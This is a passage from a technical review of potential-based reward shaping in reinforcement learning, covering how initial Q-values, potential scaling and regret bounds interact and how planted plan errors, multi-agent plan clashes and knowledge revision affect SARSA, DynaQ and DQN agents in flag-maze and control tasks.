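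The price is that early potentials become tiny. In a plan with 20 steps and b = 32, the potential at the start is 32⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰ of the goal reward. A smaller base gives a shorter push but keeps the early potentials visible:

| Base b | Moves before the total turns negative | Potential at step 0 of 20, as a share of the goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 68 | 0.000001 |
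| 32 | 344 | 10⁻³⁰ |

Such small numbers can still affect a greedy agent's choices if the values in its Q-table start at exactly zero. The agent picks the move with the highest value, so any positive amount, however small, puts a move ahead of the untried ones. If the values start at 0.01 instead, a computer adding 10⁻³⁰ to them rounds the sum back to 0.01, and the plan has no effect.

A neural network's Q-values don't start at exactly zero. Müller and Kudenko sampled Q-values from untrained networks and mostly found numbers between −1 and 1. Potentials of 10⁻³⁰ or even 10⁻⁶ are too small to stand out against differences of that size or against the errors that remain during training. With b = 32 and a goal reward of 1, the potential is 0.03 one step before the end of the plan, 0.001 two steps before and 0.00003 three steps before. The potential would probably guide a network only in the last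 two or three steps, although an agent most needs guidance in the early steps. Müller and colleagues' experiments with b = 32 use Q-tables, so they don't test this.

Small early potentials also have an advantage when the plan is wrong. In the single-flag maze with a phantom flag in room C, the agent can reach only steps 1 and 2 of the nine-step plan. The potential for being in room C is about 22 points out of 100 if potentials are linear, but about 3 billionths of a point with b = 32. That is still enough to misdirect the agent while every other value is zero, but the first real reward that reaches those states through the updates will far outweigh it.

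### Where the Q-values start

So far the calculations have assumed that Q-values start at zero and that ordinary moves pay nothing. Müller and Kudenko drop both assumptions. If every Q-value starts at Q_init, a first update raises the value of a move only if its shaped reward R′ satisfies

R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init

The plan can guide exploration only if moves that gain potential fall above this line, moves that lose potential fall below it, and moves that leave the potential unchanged fall on or below it.

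With a 20-step linear plan, a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and Q-values that start at −1, an action's first update raises its Q-value if the reward is above −0.01. A wasted move at step 10, where the potential is 0.5, earns a shaping reward of −0.005. Its Q-value therefore rises, and a greedy agent repeats it. The agent gets stuck on whatever it tried first, even if the plan is perfect.

Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) changes the reward of every ordinary move by b, and the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the task's reward for an ordinary move. (This b is unrelated to the base of the exponential potential.) In the example, b is −0.01 and the constant is 1. The wasted move at step 10 now loses 0.015 points, which puts it below the line, and the preferences between plan steps don't change.

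The repair has a limit because terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so the shaping reward on an episode's last move subtracts the whole constant. This does no harm in the example because, by Wiewiora's equivalence, starting Q-values at −1 with a constant of 1 is the same as starting them at 0 without one. It does harm when the constant has to offset the task's own rewards. If every move has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.95, the constant is −20 for Q-values that start at zero, and the agent gains about 20 points whenever an episode ends, even by running out of time.

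Scaling the potential cannot replace the shift. With a goal reward of 1 and Q-values that start at zero, Müller and Kudenko's conditions confine the potential to between 0 and 1, and it must stay below the goal reward or the agent will not be encouraged to reach the goal. Efthymiadis's scaling factor makes the potential of the last plan step equal to the goal reward, so the first successful exit from the single-flag maze leaves a Q-value of zero unchanged.

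Müller and Kudenko tested the theory in three environments. In a grid world, a Q-learning agent had to cross from one corner to the other, with a potential based on the true distance to the goal. They used initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 with γ = 0.95, and averaged five training runs per setting. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial Q-value. The other shifts brought no improvement in that time, even though the potential was a perfect guide. When every move gave a reward of −1, again only the matching shift could lead to the optimal route, but some runs learned it quickly and others never did. The failed runs kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, as one would expect when ending there earned a bonus of 20 points.

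The other two tests used DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, with γ = 0.99 and ten training runs per setting. Their potentials gave incomplete guidance. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 point per time step, for up to 500 steps. The potential rewarded a small pole angle but did not account for the rule that the cart must stay on its track. Agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster and ended with a better policy than unshaped agents. With any shift above zero, performance stayed close to zero, because a positive shift rewards the agent for dropping the pole. A shift of +1, for example, lowers the potential by 100 and so gives the agent about 100 points when the pole falls.

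In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent loses 1 point per step and has at most 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, which misleads the agent whenever the car has to slow down and turn. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and its policies were best with the theoretically recommended shift of 1. Unlike in the grid, the runs did not get stuck at the time limit.

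A later test with a different algorithm casts some doubt on the shift as a general remedy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports on agents trained to cross a small grid through the one gap in a wall. The agents saw only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and learned with PPO, a deep-learning method that adjusts the policy directly. The potential was minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Negative potentials turn the penalty for idling into a small bonus, and 3 of 10 runs looped and never learned the task. In those runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (2.1). Adding 1 to the potential restored the penalty for idling, yet 2 of 10 runs still failed, while none failed without shaping. There were few runs, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar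 chose this second test after seeing the first result, but the sign of the idling reward cannot be the whole cause of the failures.

They also tested a potential based on straight-line distance, which makes the same error as a model with a door in every wall. In a version of the task where lava replaces the wall and touching it ends the episode, the success rate with a 7 × 7 view, averaged over all of training, was 0.84 for the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 for the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two is within the noise, so the straight-line potential brought no detectable gain. With it, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Lava is a terminal state with potential zero, so stepping into it cancels the agent's negative potential. Halfway to the goal, this gives a shaping reward of about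 0.5, while the best move towards the goal gives about 0.12.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested how much error makes a potential slow learning instead of speeding it up. A simulated robot arm had to open a door, and a network learned the potential from labels indicating which of two images was closer to the goal. They capped the potential at 0.9 of the goal reward so that reaching the goal always gave some reward. They then computed the correct labels and flipped a fixed share at random, with 20 training runs for each share. Agents learned faster than unshaped ones once 60% of the labels were correct. With fewer than half correct, they tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first. Even agents with every label wrong later overtook the unshaped ones, possibly because the false rewards made them explore more.

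### Theorems that bound the cost

A few theorems bound the harm from a wrong plan over the whole of learning, not just the first updates. The oldest theory that Bahrpeyma reviews is from Laud and DeJong (2003), who measure the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. A good plan reduces this number, and a missing step increases it. Later theorems mostly bound regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start.

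Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, derived what they believe is the first bound of this type for potential-based shaping with a learner that explores as it goes and builds no model of its environment. Their agent adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. The theorem assumes episodes of H moves, rewards of at most 1 per move, and a potential that is at least the optimal value and at most H in every state. Each state-action pair contributes a term to the regret bound, and this term grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶ for pairs that are clearly poor according to the potential.

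The potential can be far from the truth and still meet this condition. In one of their examples, a robot learning to walk has an optimal value of 5.0 when unstable and 5.5 when stable. Their method produces potentials of 9.0 and 9.5, which are much too high but also differ by 0.5, so they reward stability by the right amount. Values computed naively from a clumsy demonstrator's records were −23 when unstable and −42 when stable, so shaping with them would penalise the robot for becoming stable. In grid worlds with hidden wind, potentials built from misleading records like these usually slowed learning.

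*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) measures the error in the designer's values with a factor β. It assumes that the optimal value of every state is at most β times the supplied value, for some finite β of at least 1. The algorithm is given the reward function and learns a model of the environment. It uses the supplied values to scale its exploration bonus and cap its estimates, rather than as a potential. The leading term of its regret grows in proportion to β. Only states that the supplied values cannot rule out contribute to this term, and a larger β leaves more of them. In simulated mazes, β = 1.2 and β = 1.5 made little difference, but very large β slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

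A plan that leaves something out can break this assumption. If the model omits flag B and off-plan states have potential zero, then every state in which the agent holds flag B has a supplied value of zero. Some of those states lead to the full 600 points, and no finite β can scale zero up to a positive number, so the theorem gives no bound. A phantom flag only makes values too high, which the assumption allows.

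Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, do cover arbitrary errors. Their algorithm receives a prediction of every optimal Q-value and has a setting λ between 0 and 1 that controls how long it explores before trusting the predictions. With S states, A actions and T moves in total, its regret for any predictions whatever is at most of the order of

√(T·S·A·H¹⁰/λ)

If the predictions never underrate the best action in a state, the bound improves to

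√(λ·S·A·T·H¹⁰) + √(F·T·H⁵)

where F counts the cases in which a prediction for an action matches or exceeds the state's true optimal value and could mislead the agent. Lowering λ from nearly 1 to 0.01 cuts the first term of the good case by a factor of ten and raises the bound for bad predictions by the same factor. Protection against bad advice therefore has a price that the designer can choose. But λ must also exceed S·A·H⁴/T. For the flag maze, with its 14,976 states and four moves, and with episodes of 100 moves, that means at least six trillion moves of training before the theorem applies.

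Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route. They argue that ordinary potential-based shaping need not speed up learning even with a perfect potential, because the agent still looks as far ahead as before. Their method lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ and lets a heuristic, a guess at the optimal values, stand in for the distant future. (Their λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to Golowich and Moitra's.) This makes the task easier to learn but gives up policy invariance while λ is below 1. If the heuristic is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, apart from a constant, the resulting bias is at most

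ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the bound is about 119ε. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy's discounted return can exceed 100, and the bound is uninformative when ε exceeds about 0.84. To limit the damage, the method raises λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience.

In an example with a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues found that the values of a random policy made a good heuristic because they rise and fall in the same places as the optimal values, even though the policy itself performs badly. When the heuristic was the values of a short-sighted policy, the agent went the wrong way at λ = 0.5.

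Cheng and colleagues recommend heuristics that are too low rather than too high, whereas the other three theorems need values that are high enough. The disagreement comes from the algorithms. An agent that explores systematically will test an inflated value and discard it, but may never test one that is too low. An agent that lets the heuristic replace the distant future has no such check, so an inflated value can mislead it for as long as λ stays low. The SARSA and Q-learning agents in the flag maze explore by occasional random moves and keep the full discount factor, so none of the four theorems covers them.

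## Experiments that plant errors in the plan and leave them there

Researchers have had to run experiments to learn how much a wrong plan harms learning in the flag maze. Grzes and Kudenko made the first measurements in 2008. They either added one false fact to the planner's knowledge or removed one true fact, then trained agents with the resulting plan and never corrected it.

They tested two learning algorithms, SARSA and DynaQ, and ran each setting ten times with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The share of random moves fell steadily from 30% in the first episode to 1% in the last. They report runs of 100,000 episodes, but their reward curves stop at 10,000. Grześ (2010) repeated the SARSA experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, using 10,000 episodes per run. The original runs may therefore have been a tenth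 of the stated length.

Each algorithm learned with five kinds of shaping:

- no shaping at all
- the plan step as the potential
- the number of flags held as the potential
- the sum of the plan step and the number of flags
- the value of the abstract state in an abstract MDP

### Results with a correct plan

The abstract MDP uses the same knowledge as the plan. It treats the 448 abstract states as a small decision process in which MOVE and TAKE always succeed, and a program works out the value of each state z by repeating

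V(z) ← max over z′ of [R(z, z′) + γV(z′)]

until the values settle. R is the reward for entering the goal state. With the thesis's settings (a goal reward of 100 and γ = 0.98 for this calculation), each step closer to the goal adds between one and two points. A plan marks a single path, and the abstract MDP gives every abstract state a potential that rises towards the goal.

With SARSA, only the two potentials that included the plan ever led the agent to all six flags. The abstract MDP did worse even than the less informed potentials, which is surprising, since it contains the best route from every state.

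To find out why, Grzes and Kudenko examined one run of each method. The agent with the abstract MDP visited 202 abstract states, compared with 106 for the agent with the plan, and spent little time on the best route in its early episodes. Because a state includes the flags the agent holds, each order of collecting them has its own Q-values, and an agent that tries many orders learns each one slowly. Meanwhile, it keeps getting reward for the short trip to flag D and out, so it settles on that trip. A single run is weak evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits how SARSA learns. Grzes and Kudenko suggest extracting the best path from the abstract MDP and using only that path.

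DynaQ, which averaged 5.4 flags even without shaping, collected all six in all ten runs with either of the two plan potentials.

### The four errors

Grześ and Kudenko planted four errors: a real door between rooms E and B that the planner did not know about, a false door in the same place, a missing flag B, and a plan that collects the flags in a poor order. They summarise most of the results in a sentence or two each, without curves. Grześ later published curves for the same errors with SARSA, in two settings. In the first, Q-values started at 0, as in 2008. In the second, they started at 600, the highest possible reward, which makes an agent explore far more. The second setting also subtracted one point for every move and used a γ of 1 and 100,000 episodes per run.

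| Error | SARSA, 2008 | DynaQ, 2008 | SARSA starting at 0, 2010 | SARSA starting at 600, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown shortcut | Little harm | Little harm | Plan shaping beat the faulty plan | Both plan potentials learned fastest and ended best |
| False door | "Destructive" | Close to the optimum | Six flags in 7 of 10 runs with plan shaping | Plan plus flags did better than the plan alone |
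| Missing flag B | No method beat the plan | Only plan shaping beat the plan | No method found the way round the error | Plan shaping found flag B, but unshaped agents ended best |
| Wrong order | No method beat the plan | Only plan plus flags beat the plan | Plan plus flags came close to the faulty plan's best | All shaped agents ended at the same suboptimal level |

An agent that finds the unknown door gains three plan steps at once. This error noticeably hurt only the abstract MDP's performance. In the setting that started at 600, the abstract MDP's agents ended slightly above what the faulty plan allows.

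The results for the false door conflict. The 2008 study describes its effect on SARSA as "destructive" but gives no curve or number. In the thesis two years later, most SARSA runs with the same kind of false door collected every flag. The thesis multiplies each plan step number by 600/18, or about 33, while the 2008 study used the step number alone. However, Grześ found that the scale hardly mattered when Q-values started at zero. Chance may have played some part, since seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The correct plan also failed in some runs, and neither publication reports how many, so it is unclear how much harm the false door did.

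Grześ attributes the weaker result at 600 to the agent having no guidance once the plan fails. Strictly speaking, the guidance stops only for the detour through room C and hall B and resumes in room B. Adding the flag count helped, although it doesn't guide the agent through the detour.

When the plan put the flags in the wrong order, agents trained with plan-based shaping had trouble even following it. The plan collects flags B and A first, then sends the agent back across the maze for flag C. By then, flag D and the exit are much closer than C, so the agent can easily finish early. Grześ concludes that plans should avoid routes that pass close to a shortcut to the end.

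### Why simulated updates help

DynaQ's benefit is clearest when the plan omits flag B. If an agent that has learned the five-flag plan picks up flag B by chance, it is then in states it has hardly ever visited, and what it learned about reaching the exit without flag B is stored in other entries in its table. The plan also gives it no further reward for progress.

Even if the agent gets out with all six flags, SARSA passes the reward back by only one move per trip. The agent would have to make dozens more such trips, most of them by luck, before the extra 100 points affected its decision to enter room B. Meanwhile, the five-flag route reliably earns 500 points.

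DynaQ stores the outcome of each move. Between real moves, it picks stored ones and applies the update to them again, so the reward can spread back along the whole route without the agent walking it again. In a deterministic maze, trying a move once is enough to learn its outcome. The benefit depends on the number of simulated updates. Grześ points out that with only a few, DynaQ behaves much like SARSA.

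Grzes and Kudenko reported in 2008 that only DynaQ with plan shaping did better than the five-flag plan. This seems inconsistent with unshaped DynaQ's average of 5.4 flags, which deleting flag B from the planner's knowledge cannot affect because unshaped DynaQ doesn't use the plan. The likely explanation is that they measured discounted reward. At γ = 0.99, eight extra moves are enough to cancel the advantage of 5.4 flags over 5, and unshaped agents probably took longer routes. Grzes and Kudenko don't discuss why the sum of plan step and flag count failed here, which is harder to explain because it is the only plan potential that directly rewards picking up flag B.

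### Whether a wrong plan is worse than none

Later papers draw a stronger conclusion from these experiments. Efthymiadis cites the 2008 study as showing that flawed knowledge makes agents learn worse, in some cases worse than with no knowledge. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (2013), write that it was sometimes better to ignore all prior knowledge even when only part of it was wrong.

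The 2008 study reports no such case. The nearest is SARSA with the false door, but Grzes and Kudenko do not compare it with unshaped SARSA. They do make that comparison for DynaQ with the same false door, and DynaQ performs better with the faulty plan than with no plan. They conclude that the algorithms performed best with plan shaping even when the plan contained errors, though the algorithms did not always reach the optimum. Their IEEE conference version corrects the misprinted shaping formula but reports the same results in nearly the same words, so it adds no new evidence.

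The maze is also poorly suited to testing whether a wrong plan harms SARSA agents whose Q-values start at zero. Without shaping, such an agent brings one flag to the exit, so a misled agent could do worse only by bringing none or by taking a very slow route. Harm would be visible only in agents that do well without shaping, which here are those using DynaQ or SARSA with high initial values.

Grześ did find harm in the second of these. With flag B missing from the plan and Q-values starting at 600, unshaped agents learned extremely slowly but ended with the best policy. Plan-shaped agents also found flag B, but more slowly than agents rewarded for each flag. Agents with the abstract MDP never got beyond the five-flag solution. The claim therefore has some support from the quality of the final policies after 100,000 episodes, but none from the speed of learning, and the faulty plan would still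 have been the better choice for someone who had to stop training early.

The survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) errs in the other direction by stating that evaluations demonstrate the robustness of STRIPS-based shaping to errors in the plan. The 2008 abstract mentions only an evaluation of robustness, and the results varied with the error and the algorithm. They support the survey's description for the unknown shortcut but not for the missing flag or the wrong order.

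Some of the agents that failed may have learned to maximise the total reward they were given, which would differ from the task's own total if the exit kept its potential. Grzes and Kudenko do not mention setting the potential to zero at the exit in either version, and the algorithm they print treats the exit like any other cell. In the thesis's version of the maze, the plan without flag B has 14 steps. An agent that picks up flag B on its way past, at step 8, leaves the plan and may finish with six steps' less potential than an agent that ignores the flag. If the potential is just the step number, that loss is 6 points, which is small next to the 100 points for the flag. At 600/18 points per step, the loss is 200 points, and the agent would do better to leave the flag behind.

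It is unclear whether this happened, because the agents that learned to collect flag B could have avoided the loss by completing the plan first and then going back for it. It is clear from the thesis, however, that the stored potentials of off-plan states eventually settle, because the printed algorithm resets the last plan step at the start of each episode but not those potentials.

### How far results from one maze carry

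Grzes and Kudenko argue that their results should apply to any real task with a clear goal and several ways of reaching it that bring different rewards. The maze gives good evidence about how plan errors affect learning, because everything except the planted error stays fixed and the best route is known. If agents cope with a missing door and fail with a missing flag, the kind of error must matter.

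We can learn much less from these experiments about how large or how common the damage would be elsewhere. Each type of error appears in only one place, but the damage depends on how much of the plan remains usable after the error. Each plan also contains only one planted error, whereas a person who misremembers one room may well be wrong about the next.

The maze is deterministic, which favours DynaQ in particular. If moves sometimes failed, the agent could not rely on a single remembered outcome and would need many samples before its simulated updates were reliable. None of these experiments include errors from a camera or sensor in detecting which flags the agent holds. The experiments also use a table with 14,976 states, so they do not show how a neural network would respond, since each update to a network changes its estimates for many states at once.

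### Plans that clash in a team

A plan that is correct for a single agent can fail because another agent is working in the same maze. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), Devlin and Kudenko studied this with two SARSA agents and six flags. Agent 1 started in hall A and agent 2 in room E. Each could perceive only its own position and the flags it had picked up. The episode ended when both had reached the exit, and each then received 100 points for every flag the pair had collected.

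In the joint plan, agent 1 fetches flags A and B while agent 2 fetches F, E, C and D. Each individual plan has its agent collect all six flags, as if it were alone. Every fact in the individual plans is true at the start of the episode, but the two plans cannot both succeed. Devlin and Kudenko gave both kinds of plan the same maximum potential and set the potential to zero at the end of each episode. They ran every setting 30 times, with Q-values starting at zero in the first experiments.

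All groups learned quickly, within about 300 episodes, and every shaped group ended significantly better than the unshaped one. Agents with the joint plan consistently brought all six flags. Agents with individual plans typically did too, but agent 1 walked straight to the exit while agent 2 collected them all. This took longer, so the discounted reward was significantly lower than with the joint plan.

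Agent 1 gives up for the same reason that a phantom flag ruins a plan. Its first target is flag C, which agent 2 reaches early. Efthymiadis explains that once flag C is gone, agent 1 can no longer reach any plan step that includes that flag, so its shaping rewards stop. Agent 1 loses little by leaving, because the two agents share the final reward. On the rare occasions when it did help, it ignored the beginning of its own plan and took flag D, or flags D and A, from the end of agent 2's plan.

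Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies. Rewarding each agent only for its own flags got agent 1 to take part, but both agents then left after two or three flags, by which point the next flag in their plan was often missing. The performance gap between agents with joint plans and agents with individual plans closed because both groups got worse.

Agents with individual plans did better when their Q-values started at 600 instead of zero. They now sometimes learned to divide the flags, though less often than joint-plan agents had when starting from zero. The improvement was not significant at the 0.05 level used in the rest of the study (p = 0.064), and they still ended significantly below the joint-plan group. The extra exploration also took time, and with twelve flags Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run in this setting because repeating it would have been impractical.

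They also made the plans clash less. In one version, both agents still planned to collect all six flags but did not compete for a flag until their second or third. In another, each planned for five flags, four of them shared, and in a third, each planned for four, two of them shared. With Q-values starting at 600, fewer and later clashes mainly shortened learning. With Q-values starting at zero, fewer clashes could also improve the final result. But drawing up such plans requires knowing what both agents intend, which the individual plans were meant to avoid.

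Adding a third agent helped the individual plans. With twelve flags and the new agent starting in the middle of the maze, each agent had some flags it could reliably reach first. Agent 1 usually took flags A and G, agent 2 took C, E, F and K, and agent 3 took B and H. It hardly mattered who collected the other four. Compared with the two-agent maze, agents with individual plans did about as well, while unshaped agents did significantly worse. Individual plans beat no shaping in all of the team experiments, so these results also don't support the claim that a wrong plan is worse than none.

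Efthymiadis repeated the comparison with two agents in three mazes, which had 6 flags and 7 rooms, 12 flags and 7 rooms, and 12 flags and 12 rooms. Each maze had 30 runs of 50,000 episodes. With individual plans, one agent again headed for the exit. With abstract MDPs, each agent also acted as if it were alone, but the pair performed close to the level of the joint plan. If agent 2 takes flags E and F, the states in which agent 1 holds them never occur, but the abstract MDP still gives agent 1 a potential that rises along other routes.

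In 2008, those many routes had distracted a single SARSA agent that had a correct model. They became useful once another agent could block the best route. Other differences between the experiments could also matter. Efthymiadis's agents used eligibility traces and made 30% of their moves at random throughout training, whereas the 2008 agents had reduced their random moves to 1% by the end.

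## Experiments in which the agent finds and corrects errors in its plan

An agent whose plan contains a phantom flag collects evidence against the plan in every episode, because it never reaches the exit with that flag. In the experiments described so far, the agent could not use this evidence. In a method called knowledge revision, the agent uses it to correct its domain model while it learns. The planner then computes a new plan, which supplies the potential from then on. Efthymiadis and colleagues introduced the method in a short 2013 abstract and worked it out for false flags in a 2016 article. Efthymiadis's 2014 thesis treats missing flags more fully and adds a test in a commercial video game.

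The idea of correcting a planner's model by experiment predates the York group's work. *SPOTTER* (2020) recounts that early symbolic AI researchers had agents design experiments to find operators missing from the agents' models. The York group added the step of using the corrected model to generate shaping reward.

### Searching for a flag that may not exist

At the start of training, the program lists every flag in the plan and gives each one a confidence value. After each episode, it recomputes the value as

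confidence = successes / failures

Here successes is the number of episodes so far in which the agent found the flag, and failures is the number in which it did not. If the confidence falls below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking. The plan does not change yet, and the agent behaves as usual until it enters the room where the flag should be according to the model.

There it stops following its Q-values and starts a depth-first search, a standard procedure that follows one path as far as it goes and then returns to the last point with an unexplored branch. A textbook search picks the next place to visit. This agent can't do that, because it doesn't know in advance where a move will take it, so it picks untried actions instead:

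1. The agent takes a random action that it has not yet tried in its current cell.
2. If it reaches a new cell in the room, the program adds that cell and its actions to a map.
3. If the agent has tried every action in its cell, or has stepped out of the room, the program puts it back in the last cell that still has an untried action.
4. The search ends when the agent finds the flag or when no untried actions remain.

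Every action and every jump takes one time step, which keeps the comparison with other agents fair. For a room of 6 by 6 cells, Efthymiadis describes the worst case as a graph with 36 cells and 60 connections. The agent needs more than 60 moves, since it tries each connection from both ends. If bumping into a wall counts as an action, trying four actions in each of the 36 cells takes 144 moves, plus the jumps.

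The agent makes no learning updates during the search, because it would otherwise learn from whatever rewards and penalties lay along a random path. The shaping formula implies a small side effect. An agent that finds a real flag while searching moves up a plan step without receiving the reward for it, but still gives up the higher potential later. Its shaping rewards for that episode then add up to slightly too little, though a few such episodes would do no lasting harm.

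If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the flag's confidence and the agent resumes its normal behaviour. If it doesn't, the program deletes the flag's location from the model at the end of the episode and calls the planner again.

### From ten abstract states to five

In the single-flag maze with the phantom flag C, the agent goes through the whole cycle of finding and correcting errors in its plan. It starts with a ten-state plan that leads it to room C and gives it no reward after that.

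After the first episode, flag C has a confidence of 0, so the program marks it. In the second episode, the agent walks into room C, searches it and finds nothing. The program deletes the fact that flag C is in room C, and the planner returns the correct plan with five abstract states. If the top potential is 100 points in both cases, the agent's incentives change as follows:

| Abstract state | Potential with the ten-state plan | Potential with the five-state plan |
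|---|---|---|
| In hall A, no flag | 0 | 0 |
| In hall B, no flag | 11 | 0, kept from hall A |
| In room C, no flag | 22 | 0, kept from hall A |
| In room A, no flag | 0, kept from hall A | 25 |
| In room A, holding flag A | 0, kept from hall A | 50 |
| In hall A, holding flag A | 0, kept from hall A | 75 |
| In room D, holding flag A | 0, kept from hall A | 100 |

So deleting one false fact removes the lure of room C and also restores the reward for every step towards the real flag.

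Efthymiadis and colleagues mention deleting only flag C's location, but the goal must also change. If it still required the robot to hold flag C, the planner would find no plan. Their new plan leaves out flag C, so the program presumably builds the goal from the list of flags in the model.

When a plan contains several phantom flags, following it helps the agent find these errors. The agent can complete every step before the first phantom flag, so the shaping reward draws it into the room it needs to search. Once the program deletes that flag, the new plan leads the agent to the next phantom flag. This is an inference from how the method works. However, an agent that wanders into a later room will search that room sooner.

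### Unclear details of the confidence rule

The printed confidence formula divides successes by failures, so it divides by zero until the agent has missed a flag at least once. But in the worked example by Efthymiadis and colleagues, a flag that the agent finds in the first episode has a confidence of 1, which is the result of dividing successes by episodes. If the program also divides by episodes, the threshold of 0.3 means a success rate of 30%. Under the printed formula, it means a success rate of about 23% (3 successes in 13 episodes).

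It is also unclear whether a reset changes only the confidence value or also clears the record used to calculate it. Suppose the agent misses a real flag in its first 50 episodes and then finds it in a search. If the program resets only the confidence value, the next calculation from the full record gives 1/50, and the agent searches the room again on its next visit. It would take 15 successes for the flag's confidence value to get back to the threshold. Clearing the record as well avoids this problem.

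The accounts also differ on when checking begins. In the worked example in Efthymiadis and colleagues' article, it begins after the first episode. Elsewhere in the article, they say it begins only after a few hundred episodes, so that the agent can first estimate its knowledge. In the thesis experiments, the first revisions came at around episode 50, which fits neither account.

These details affect how much work the method takes, because in early episodes most of the marks probably fall on real flags, nearly all of which an untrained agent misses. Without the search, the program could delete every flag with low confidence and leave only flag D, which is next to the start, in the model. Efthymiadis argues that the agent can never delete a true fact, since a complete search of the room in a deterministic maze will always find a flag that is there.

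### What the belief-revision terms mean

The York researchers take their vocabulary from belief revision, a branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the problem with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. These imply that the bird is white. If it turns out to be black, at least one of the four statements must be given up, and logic alone does not determine which.

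The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes three ways of changing a set of beliefs K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other statements that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the set consistent.

Revision can be built from the other two. To accept p, one first contracts by its negation and then expands by p:

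K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Many theories rank beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful a belief is for inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. If the rule about white swans ranks lowest in the example, the database loses it and keeps the other three statements.

Gärdenfors traces the difficulty of belief revision to facts that follow from other facts. The flag maze avoids this difficulty, since no other fact in the model implies that flag C is in room C and the program can delete that fact alone. Adding the location of a newly found flag also contradicts nothing in the model. The theory therefore contributes little beyond the names "contraction" for deleting a fact and "expansion" for adding one, and Efthymiadis acknowledges that its rules for rational revision are not fully relevant here.

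The comparison between confidence and entrenchment is also loose. Entrenchment determines which of several conflicting beliefs to drop, whereas a low confidence value only triggers a test of one belief. A flag with zero confidence stays in the model if the agent then finds it.

The theory would be more useful if a flag were misplaced. Suppose the model has flag A in room B and the agent finds it in room A. If the program only adds the new location, the model has flag A in two rooms. If the model also had a rule that a flag can be in only one place, it would now be inconsistent, and the program would have to delete the old location first, as in the formula above. But the facts would then no longer be independent. Efthymiadis did not run this test with plan-based shaping. The thesis says in one passage that the same techniques can handle wrong rooms and connections, but later says that the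 plan-based method does not handle wrong connections and misplaced flags efficiently.

### Adding a flag that the model lacks

The procedure for incomplete knowledge is shorter. At the end of each episode, the program compares the flags the agent has collected with those in the model. It adds any new flags to the model, and the planner computes a new plan. No search is necessary, because the agent proved that these flags exist by picking them up.

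In one of Efthymiadis's examples, the model contains only flag D in room D, but there is also a flag A in hall A, where the agent starts. The original plan has three abstract states: in hall A, in room D, and in room D holding flag D. After the agent steps on flag A by chance, the plan gains a state, in hall A holding flag A, and both later states also include holding flag A.

This procedure depends on luck in a way that the search does not. If the plan includes a flag that doesn't exist, following the plan leads the agent to the error, but the agent has no reason to go near flag B when the plan omits it. The agent will probably find a missing flag if the plan crosses that flag's room anyway. Otherwise, it can reach the room only through random moves, which made up 10% of its moves in these experiments, or by wandering before its Q-values settle.

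The rule also treats everything the agent finds as worth fetching. That is reasonable in the maze, where every flag earns 100 points. In a house full of worthless objects, the program would add each one to the plan as soon as the robot picked it up, and the extra steps would weaken the guidance towards useful objects.

### Results in the flag maze

In the 2016 article, Efthymiadis and colleagues compared three SARSA agents: one with a faulty plan it could revise, one with the same faulty plan but no ability to revise it, and one with the correct plan. They tested one, two and three false flags and trained each agent for 50,000 episodes, with ten runs per setting. Efthymiadis raised the number of runs to 30, added an agent without shaping, and also tested missing flags and mixtures of false and missing ones.

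In every experiment, agents that could not revise their plan performed worse than agents with the correct plan throughout training. Agents that could revise it performed poorly for a few hundred episodes and then caught up with the correct-plan agents. This held even with eight false flags, which outnumbered the real ones. Both publications show these results as curves with standard errors and report no significance tests.

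Efthymiadis saved every new plan, which showed when the agents made their repairs. With false flags, the agents began revising at around episode 50 and had a correct model by episode 400. With missing flags, they began at around episode 100 and had a correct model by episode 600. In both cases, the repairs took about 1% of the training.

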